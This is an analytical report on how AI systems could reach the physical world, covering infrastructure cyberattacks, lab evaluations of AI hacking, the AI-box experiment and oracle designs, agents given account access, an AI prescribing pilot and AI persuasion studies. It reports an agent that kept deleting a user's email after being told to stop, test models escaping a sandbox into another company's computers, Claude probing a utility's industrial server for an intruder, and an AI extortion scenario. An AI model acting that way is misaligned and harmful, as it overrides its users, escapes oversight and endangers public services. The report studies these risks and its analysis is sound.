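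Thomas Rid, a political scientist at King's College London, had already argued against this kind of prediction in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", a 2011 article that became a book in 2013. He followed Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, in defining an act of war as one that is potentially lethal, is a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and has a political purpose. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and thought cyber war was highly unlikely in future.

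His colleague John Stone replied in 2013, in "Cyber War Will Take Place!", that war requires force but doesn't have to be lethal. On that view, sabotaging a factory with nobody inside can be an act of war. Stone seems right about how people ordinarily use the word "war", but a water company can't learn what to expect from a dispute over its definition.

Panetta's and Rid's forecasts conflict less than their titles suggest. Panetta described what could happen and gave no date, so years without such an attack don't prove him wrong. Rid's forecast is easier to disprove, because a single deadly attack by a government trying to extract a concession would count against it. Fourteen years after Panetta's speech, no cyberattack on operational technology is publicly known to have killed anyone. The closest case is a 2024 attack on a London blood-testing company, which delayed a patient's results.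 The hospital later listed the delay among the factors that contributed to the patient's death. But the attackers were criminals who wanted money, and the computers they disabled processed test results rather than controlling machinery. Rid's forecast has held up better so far, partly because he defined war so narrowly.

Less dramatic attacks may also matter more than spectacular ones. In *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist* (2014), the strategist Martin Libicki suggested an analogy with the First World War, in which Germany kept its prized battle fleet in port for years while its submarines came close to winning the war by sinking supply ships. The costliest cyberattack on record fits the analogy fairly well. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that erased data on office computers around the world. The White House put the damage at more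 than $10 billion, a figure repeated in *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a threat model published on LessWrong. The attack stopped ports and factories without tampering with cranes or production lines, because the owners lost the records they needed to operate.

### What human attackers achieved

The table gives the main cases in which people used computers to affect equipment. The first was a government experiment.

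| Case | Physical effect | Recovery | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, Idaho, March 2007 | A 27-ton diesel generator wrecked | None needed, since the aim was to destroy it | US government researchers |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged | Iran replaced them within months | The United States and Israel, according to press reports; neither has admitted it |
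| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Blackout for about 225,000 customers | Power back within six hours; remote control impaired for months | Russian military intelligence, according to Ukraine and the United States |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Blackout affecting about a fifth of the city's demand | A little over an hour | The same Russian unit, according to the United States |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | No heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in freezing weather | Nearly two days | Not publicly established |
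| Minnesota, July 2026 | Intrusions at more than 30 water systems; one town's plant stopped | 90 minutes at that plant, then at least a week of manual operation | Iran suspected, not confirmed |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small generator offline | Four days | Iran-linked hackers, according to newspapers; the government has not said |

The Aurora test showed that software could destroy a heavy machine, not just switch it off. In a video that CNN broadcast in September 2007, the generator shakes and pours out smoke. This evidence was limited, though, because the researchers owned the generator and had arranged the test themselves, and no operator was trying to save the machine. Tests of AI models 19 years later have much the same limitation.

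Iran's engineers countered Stuxnet to some extent by replacing broken centrifuges, though for months they didn't know the cause. In November 2010, four months after the worm became public, Iran's government acknowledged that a cyberattack had damaged its enrichment programme, as Morton recounts in *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace. A sceptic writing in 2014 repeated a press estimate that Stuxnet had ruined a fifth of the centrifuges. Later estimates are usually about 1,000 out of roughly 9,000, or 11%. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010, and analysts still disagree about whether the worm delayed the programme by a year or hardly at all. Stuxnet's makers had reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type, which few hackers could obtain.

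The Ukrainian blackouts were short mainly because people could still work the equipment by hand. In 2015, crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on. The 2016 attack is the more interesting precedent for AI because the attackers' software gave the commands by itself. Security researchers later concluded that the attackers had meant it to cause lasting damage. It did not, and the outage lasted about a fifth as long as the longest ones in 2015.

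The same Russian unit launched another cyberattack on Ukraine's power system in October 2022, timed to coincide with a mass missile strike, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Missiles and drones did far more harm. By mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister said they had disabled almost half of the country's energy system. Accidents have also done more harm than hackers. In April 2025, a failure to control voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people, for up to 16 hours. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

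Many attempts to disable infrastructure fail. Pro-Russian hackers tried to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in the spring of 2025, according to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a page from a company that sells security training. Sweden's minister of civil defence disclosed the attempt only in April 2026. In December 2025 attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy system through its smaller power sources. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, treats that episode as a warning about insecure new equipment. Governments can keep failed attacks secret for a year or permanently, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such attacks succeed.

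The record probably understates what the strongest attackers could do. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes Nitro Zeus, a reported American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and power grid if nuclear negotiations failed. Anonymous intelligence sources said that American hackers were already waiting inside the civilian networks, and called Stuxnet "a back alley operation" by comparison. The United States never carried out the plan. American officials have since accused Chinese hackers of gaining similar access to American infrastructure. Governments hold back because they fear retaliation or want to keep their access for a war, but a hostile AI might have neither reason.

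### Minnesota, July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers got into the equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The outcome was less serious than that number sounds, because the state counted any system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply suffered (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

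The water supply came closest to being disrupted in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. The attackers shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant. Public works staff noticed the well was malfunctioning, isolated the affected computers, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours, but they never lost water because the city's tower usually holds enough for two days.

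The water stored in the tower gave Braham more time to respond than an electricity grid would have. Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, and few places store enough power for two days. Stopping a power station therefore has an effect at once, but a hacker who stops a waterworks has to keep it stopped until the tower empties. Attackers who contaminated the water, as Panetta feared, would not have to wait. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the disruption risked letting untreated groundwater into the pipes, but there is no report that anyone drank any.

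Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis with about 80,000 people, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected them and ran the equipment by hand until communications were working again the next day, with no effect on water levels or quality. Braham's plant was still off the internet a week later, so one of the two people in the public works department had to be inside the building to change anything, the mayor explained in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

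By mid-August, utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the hackers altered the water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Dirty water can seep into the pipes when pressure drops. The pressure changes and boil-water notices are the most serious effects on the public reported from the campaign.

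Investigators hadn't named a culprit in the weeks after the attacks. Federal agencies had warned a few days before the attacks that Iranian hackers were targeting this kind of equipment, and the attacks followed American missile strikes on Iran. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, thought it sensible to "treat it like it's Iran until proven otherwise". That is reasonable for a utility deciding what to protect, but the evidence against Iran is circumstantial.

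An attack took a small British generator offline for four days in the same month. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that it was running again before the public heard of the attack. This was the longest complete stoppage of the summer, but it affected people the least. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said that "nobody lost power" and that the generator was tiny compared with what most people would call a power station, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

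Water companies are poorly defended. The United States has tens of thousands of separate water systems, many run by a handful of people with no computer security staff. Jen Easterly, who used to run the federal cybersecurity agency, described the problem as a geopolitical threat met with municipal defenses. The EPA tried to require basic precautions under President Biden, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

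### An intruder's AI in Monterrey

None of these attacks required AI. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) described industrial systems as hard to hack because their layout and communication methods differ so much from those of ordinary computers. They expected that machine learning could change this. The first good evidence on their forecast comes from Mexico.

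Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole a great deal of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. The security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's files. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, studied more than 350 of them and described what happened at the utility in January in *AI in the Breach*.

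The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the offices to the utility's industrial systems. Nobody had mentioned such systems, but within hours Claude had identified the server's purpose, judged it a valuable target and looked for a way through. It then tried to get in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems, and the attacker showed no real knowledge of such systems.

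The episode supports Cary and Cebul's forecast in one respect, since the model supplied knowledge that its user seems to have lacked. Dragos concluded that AI made industrial systems more visible to intruders who might otherwise have overlooked them. It also concluded that current models brought no new ability to attack those systems, and that fear of autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure went beyond anything it had seen in real intrusions. This scepticism deserves some weight because Dragos benefits commercially from that fear. The company also advised closer monitoring of industrial networks, but that advice calls for slightly more caution because Dragos sells the means of doing it.

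This does not count as unsanctioned use on the report's scale, even though Claude took initiative. The attacker was running the model, and its focus on the utility's most valuable systems fit the job the attacker had given it. Anthropic forbids such uses, but the attacker gave the instructions.

In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of another campaign, in which hackers were using AI to write programs for probing industrial controllers in the United States. The programs were disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies called this "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" because AI greatly reduced the expertise and time that such tools require (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). They thought the hackers were probably exploring targets for later attacks, and did not attribute the activity to anyone.

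The warning came three weeks after the Minnesota attacks and concerned the same general type of equipment, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI helped cause them. Experts told Sabin that AI saved hackers the time they would once have spent reading manuals or obtaining a device to practise on, but did not fundamentally change how they got in. If so, the main change is that more people can attempt an attack, and the risk may grow most for small utilities that attackers used to ignore.

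### Tests in laboratories

In the summer of 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, had Claude Sonnet 4 re-create attacks on a model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could practise against them. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours, where a human expert would have needed several weeks. The laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) gives the time as minutes instead of weeks, perhaps because it counts individual operations and not the whole reconstruction. The researchers had built many of Claude's tools in advance. When one failed, Claude found another way to do the same thing.

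The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a harder test called Cooling Tower, in which a model must get through an entire simulated network, including operational technology, unaided. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, failed to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the model got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers, so the failure is almost no evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

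A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower the following month, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The change is still informative because it took weeks and came from an update to an existing model. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, of a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. That simulation would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

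In October, Frenos, a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, published a test of ten AI models. It gave them information about possible targets and asked them to work out how an attacker could achieve a given objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others, which Frenos considered among the most advanced, succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best non-American one did better than those three, at 36.2%, and the best American one succeeded 5.2% of the time.

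With so many attempts, luck can't explain differences of that size, but the actual cause is harder to identify. A cautious model that refuses to help might score as badly as an incapable one, and outsiders can't check because Frenos kept the models' names secret. The models also only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. A plan that looks sound on paper may fail in practice if, for example, a system requires a password the plan didn't anticipate.

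The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI agents act on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case they went from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They tried another approach when something blocked them, and they made physical equipment move. These results are enough for a grade of "demonstrated".

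Both companies profit when utilities are worried. Frenos' chief executive, Brian Proctor, was also among the experts quoted about the August advisory, which he called "the first half of an effects operation". Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments. The companies' results broadly agree with those of AISI, which sells nothing, so there is no reason to dismiss them. But a company can choose which scenarios to test, and it would have had less reason to hold a press briefing if its laboratory had stopped the AI.

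### What the simulations leave out

AISI's networks had no defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore declines to say how its results would apply to well-defended systems.

Some arithmetic shows how much an alarm could matter. AISI's corporate simulation has 32 steps. Suppose that in a real company each step carried a 5% chance that somebody would notice and throw the intruder out. If those chances were independent, an AI that never made a mistake would finish unnoticed with a probability of

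0.95³² ≈ 19%.

The 5% figure is invented, and an AI that knew it could be caught would presumably be more careful. It could also try again at another company. At a 19% chance of success, attacks on a thousand similar targets would result in about 190 break-ins.

The simulations may be more realistic for small utilities than for large ones. Braham has two people in its public works department and no prospect of round-the-clock monitoring, so an undefended network is a fair model of its computers. The city was protected because an operator noticed a fault in the well, the water tower was full, and people could run the plant by hand. A test that ends when the AI reaches the controls leaves out these protections. Letting the test continue for two days, with operators trying to keep the water flowing, would be more informative.

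Other omissions make the models look weaker than they are. AISI limited how much computing each attempt could use and found that performance was still improving at the limit. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its researchers expect a better one to raise the scores. The models AISI tested in the spring were no longer the newest by December. An AI can also cause trouble without succeeding. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, so a clumsy attempt might stop a plant that the intruder only wanted to inspect.

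### Threatening to break things

In 2014, one contributor rejected the distinction between damage and control, quoting the novel *Dune*: "He who can destroy a thing, controls a thing." An AI that could black out a country at will might not need to run the power stations, because it could make demands of the people who do.

Criminals try a version of this every day. In May 2021 a gang disabled office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast, and Colonial paid the gang about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The FBI later recovered roughly half. The gang received only one payment, and the pipeline was running again within a week under its owner's control. The gang would have found it much harder to keep giving orders, because a victim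 who knows about an intruder can disconnect the computers, as Braham did, and every new demand gives the police another chance to trace the sender.

An AI that could disable thousands of utilities and keep returning would have far more leverage than that gang. Large countries with this kind of access have so far preferred to hide it, so there is little evidence about how a population would respond to such a threat. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which is about AI agents built for military cyberattacks, criticises other accounts of AI catastrophe for showing only that a disaster is conceivable, without helping anyone decide what to do. The same criticism applies to the blackmail scenario, although it does suggest keeping equipment that people can operate when the computers are off.

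On the report's scale, AI control of infrastructure with the owner's permission has been in use since 2018 at the latest. That year Google announced that software from DeepMind was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the software read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, and it cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average. Google's ordinary control system checked each setting before applying it, and engineers could take over at any time. There is no public case of AI taking control of infrastructure without permission, although AI systems have broken into computers during companies' own tests.

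## Access that people gave willingly

Google let DeepMind's software control its cooling because that saved electricity. A decade earlier, people who argued about dangerous AI had mostly assumed that the makers of a powerful system would keep it away from anything it could affect. They imagined a boxed AI, which its makers would keep off the internet and allow to communicate with only a few people, and they disagreed about whether these restrictions would contain it.

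### Talking to the gatekeeper

Sceptics said that a person guarding a boxed AI could always refuse to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky challenged two of them to a role-play. He played the AI, each sceptic played the gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other in private for at least two hours. Yudkowsky talked his way out both times, so he did not have to pay the $10 he had promised if he lost the first game or the $20 for the second.

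The rules he published afterwards seem fair to the gatekeeper. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until time runs out. Neither player may reveal the conversation. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read the winning argument could say that it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a real guard.

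Yudkowsky later played three more games and lost two, according to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*. Three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and he called the first results anecdotal. Other people have tried the game too, including Tuxedage, who reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*

In one game that the AI lost, the gatekeeper hadn't released it after two hours and 20 minutes, but had given it the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had let it release tiny robots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper won because Yudkowsky's rules count only a deliberate decision to free the AI. Under those rules, accepting a complex blueprint or allowing a connection that can only fetch web pages doesn't count, although he wrote that a real AI could obviously use either to get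 loose. This made sense for his question, which was whether talk alone could change a determined person's mind, but it left out the possibility that people would give an AI what it needed without ever deciding to release it.

### An AI that only answers questions

Other writers proposed an "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions. Karnofsky's "tool" AI was a similar idea. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous, partly because a person who follows a harmful answer takes the action that the AI can't take itself.

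In 2017 Armstrong and a colleague suggested making the oracle choose from a short list of answers. The most information that one answer can then carry, in bits, is

log₂(number of permitted answers).

An AI that picks from a list of 1,024 answers can convey 10 bits of information, while one that writes a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters can convey 2,000. A short list leaves an AI very little room to hide a plan. But people have to write the list, so it can't include an invention nobody has thought of.

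Yudkowsky and Soares made a broader version of this objection. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall sceptics saying about fifteen years earlier that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares replied at the time that burying the computers in concrete would make an AI "safe, but useless". If it could talk to only one person, Alice, and she followed instructions she didn't fully understand to build something no human could design, the AI would be acting on the physical world through her.

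By 2025 they found the question "rather quaint", because AI companies were making every effort to connect their systems to the internet. They pointed out that Microsoft and Apple were already promoting AI that could see people's email, photos and calendars.

### Browsers, keyboards and passwords

ChatGPT was fairly close to an oracle when OpenAI released it in November 2022, since it could only produce text and couldn't look anything up. But a million people signed up within five days, so access was never limited to a few trained gatekeepers.

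The isolation ended within months. In February 2023 Microsoft connected an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. On 23 March OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Instacart, which delivered Fowler's eggs two years later, was among the first companies included. The browser could fetch pages but couldn't submit forms, a limit that OpenAI said would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Yudkowsky had described almost exactly this connection in 2002 as an obvious way for an AI to escape. Fetching pages can also send information out, because the program chooses the addresses it requests and can include a message in them.

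A week later the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that made GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out one after another. Someone soon told a copy to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. This did no harm, but it is strong evidence against the idea that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI such a goal.

OpenAI withdrew the browser for nearly three months that summer out of concern for publishers, because ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page. It closed the plug-ins in April 2024, after introducing other ways to connect ChatGPT to outside services.

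In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a whole computer, the way Operator later used a browser. Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. While its staff were recording a demonstration, Claude stopped writing code and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park. This version completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work on which people scored about 72%. Operator scored 38.1% in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on an updated version of the test that September.

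As the systems improved, people let them into their accounts. The figures for adoption are uneven:

- By October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in November 2023, but most of them used it for conversation.
- Press reports put the weekly users of ChatGPT's agent mode at about 4 million soon after its launch in July 2025, and at under 1 million a few months later.
- In a McKinsey survey in the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them.
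- Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer, was earning more than $1 billion a year by November 2025 and $2.5 billion by the following February.

Programmers gave agents far more access than shoppers did. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but users can turn this off with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let it work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were still watching but had stopped approving each step.

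OpenClaw, a free agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, took this further in early 2026. It ran on its owner's computer, and people connected it to their email, calendars and messaging apps. In February Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told hers to suggest emails to delete but do nothing until she approved. The agent lost track of that instruction and began emptying her inbox. It kept going when she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer. As with Fowler's eggs, the agent used its access in a way the user had not approved, although the damage was only to her email.

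Developers still use boxes for testing. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models under test got out of one and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This use was unsanctioned, but it did not extend to the physical world.

### Why the assumption failed, and who doubted it

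Sceptics who thought a box could contain an AI can fairly say that they meant a superhuman AI, and that the model OpenAI connected to the web in 2023 was not one. Companies gave access to systems that seemed too weak to do much damage with it, then left it in place as the systems improved. Customers would have complained if companies had removed it. The 2002 game tested only whether a person would decide to release a dangerous AI, and nobody ever had to make that decision.

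Yudkowsky and Soares explain the change mainly by money. An AI that can read email and use the web earns more than one that can't, and a cautious company would lose its customers to a less cautious one. They add that there are now far too many interactions for people to monitor effectively. The numbers support them on that point. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Somebody who read one every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would get through 14,400, so reading them all would take

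18 billion ÷ 14,400 = 1.25 million people.

Companies do most of this monitoring with software instead, which is cheaper but relies on one AI system to detect what another is doing.

Their claim that any useful access sacrifices safety is harder to accept for present systems. A spending limit on an agent's card reduces the harm the agent can do but still lets it buy groceries. The claim is more convincing for the kind of AI they had in mind, one so capable that nobody could tell what its work was for.

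Some people did expect AI to be given access willingly. In the 2014 LessWrong discussion, contributors suggested that an AI might run a lawful business or give advice worth following, and one thought people would hand over resources to keep up with competitors. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, described the public coming to trust AI more as smarter systems caused fewer accidents. In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs wouldn't remain tools, because a system that acts on its own conclusions is more useful and more profitable than one that waits for a person. Branwen's essay is probably the best early account of what happened, since it relied on ordinary commercial incentives and didn't assume a deceptive AI or a gullible guard.

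### Permission to prescribe

A password lets an agent do whatever the password's owner can do, but prescribing medicine normally also requires a state licence. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. It is the first such pilot for initial prescriptions (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

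KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the pictures and recommends a treatment. The prescription goes to the patient or to a local pharmacy, and the patient checks in every week. An existing business does the physical work, as with Fowler's eggs.

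The system is allowed to do very little. It treats adults with mild or moderate acne, and can choose only creams and other treatments for the skin, from a list that people approved in advance. That makes it rather like the oracle with a short list of answers, except that a pharmacy acts on the answer. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the oversight loosens:

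| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out |
| Second | About 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Third | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the first hundred patients were critically important, in addition to more than 10,000 cases the company had already tested. A hundred patients can reveal a common problem but not a rare one. Even if none of them had a serious problem, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The company also says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with its recommendations for up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage. Doctors also disagree with each other about acne, however.

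The third stage depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the system issues 500 prescriptions a week, five of them are seriously wrong, and a physician checks 50 at random. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of finding at least one of the five that week is about

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Over four weeks it rises to about 88%. That is probably good enough for acne cream, which is more likely to irritate the skin than to injure anyone, but would be poor supervision for an AI that prescribed heart medicine.

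The legal arrangement makes it unusually clear who is responsible. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the state relaxes some of its rules for twelve months and says this is not an endorsement. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The RentAHuman worker who is unsure which of three names to sue has no such protection. Nolla must also report to the state every month, including figures such as how many patients it has served.

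Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The same questions apply to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

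In April 2026, three months after the renewals began, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state defended the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), saying that the AI must refer a case to a physician when the information conflicts, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review. The state included board members in planning the acne pilot.

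The acne pilot rates at least "demonstrated" because it began as a supervised project. It would become "in use" once the AI issued prescriptions without prior approval. Nolla hadn't publicly said by early December whether this had happened.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

An AI could also affect the world without an account or licence, by persuading people. Yudkowsky's game had tested this on a handful of people, and from 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities tested it on tens of thousands.

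The largest experiments measured opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both methods had more effect than tailoring the message to the listener, which many people had feared most. Both also made the models' claims less accurate.

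*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed those ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

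| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The 2014 sceptic doubted that an AI would be much better than people at manipulating people, which now looks about right only if the AI has to type at human speed.

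When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions affect the physical world only when people act on them, so other experiments measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

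Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue worked well on their opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI could rely on people who were already willing, as on RentAHuman.

The comparison with the canvassers also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. At the AI's rate, a million ten-minute conversations would add about £213,000 in donations. But the participants in these studies were paid to listen, and the researchers suspect that getting people's attention would be the main difficulty elsewhere.

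Mixing vials for a stranger is a much bigger request than a signature or 21 pence, which people can give with almost no sacrifice. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, the people in these studies also had no strong reason to refuse. The experiments therefore reveal little about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous or criminal act, and researchers couldn't ethically run an experiment that tested this directly.

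### Advice that people asked for

People also act on chatbots' advice when nobody is campaigning to persuade them. In a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI and academic economists classed about half of the messages as requests for information or advice. Many of those requests must lead to physical acts, such as cooking a meal or repairing a tap, although nobody counts how many.

Some of the results have been serious. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. The company denies responsibility. In 2025 doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide he bought online, and three months later he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked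 ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, along with a statement that context mattered.

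## How the early forecasts score

By December 2026, AI systems were routinely using four of the five routes from the early debate, and none of the five had led to a catastrophe. The publicly known cases of the fifth route, ordering DNA and running experiments in remote laboratories, were still supervised projects. People had also given AI systems access to their accounts on a scale that few early writers expected.

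The table's first proposal for each route is the earliest one found in writing about AI from 2005 to 2016, though novelists probably described the routes sooner. The last column counts only harm that occurred while an AI system was using the route, so it excludes Knight Capital's losses and the Ukrainian blackouts.

| Route | First proposal found | Available | Demonstrated with AI | Grade in December 2026 | Worst confirmed harm |
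|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired people | 2006 | 2005 | 2023 | In use; unsanctioned use in 2025 | A $31.43 grocery bill |
| DNA and remote laboratories | 2006 | DNA before 2006, laboratories by the mid-2010s | Laboratories 2023, DNA orders not yet | DNA available, laboratories demonstrated | None |
| Financial markets | 2006 | Before 2006 | 2025 | In use; one unsanctioned case, of mining cryptocurrency | Account owners' trading losses |
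| Robots, vehicles and drones | 2006, as something an AI wouldn't need | By 2001 | 2005 | In use; unsanctioned only in the sense of malfunctions | Deaths in war, on human orders |
| Infrastructure | 2014 | By 2007 | 2018 with the owner's permission, 2026 as a laboratory attack | In use with permission, demonstrated as an attack | None |
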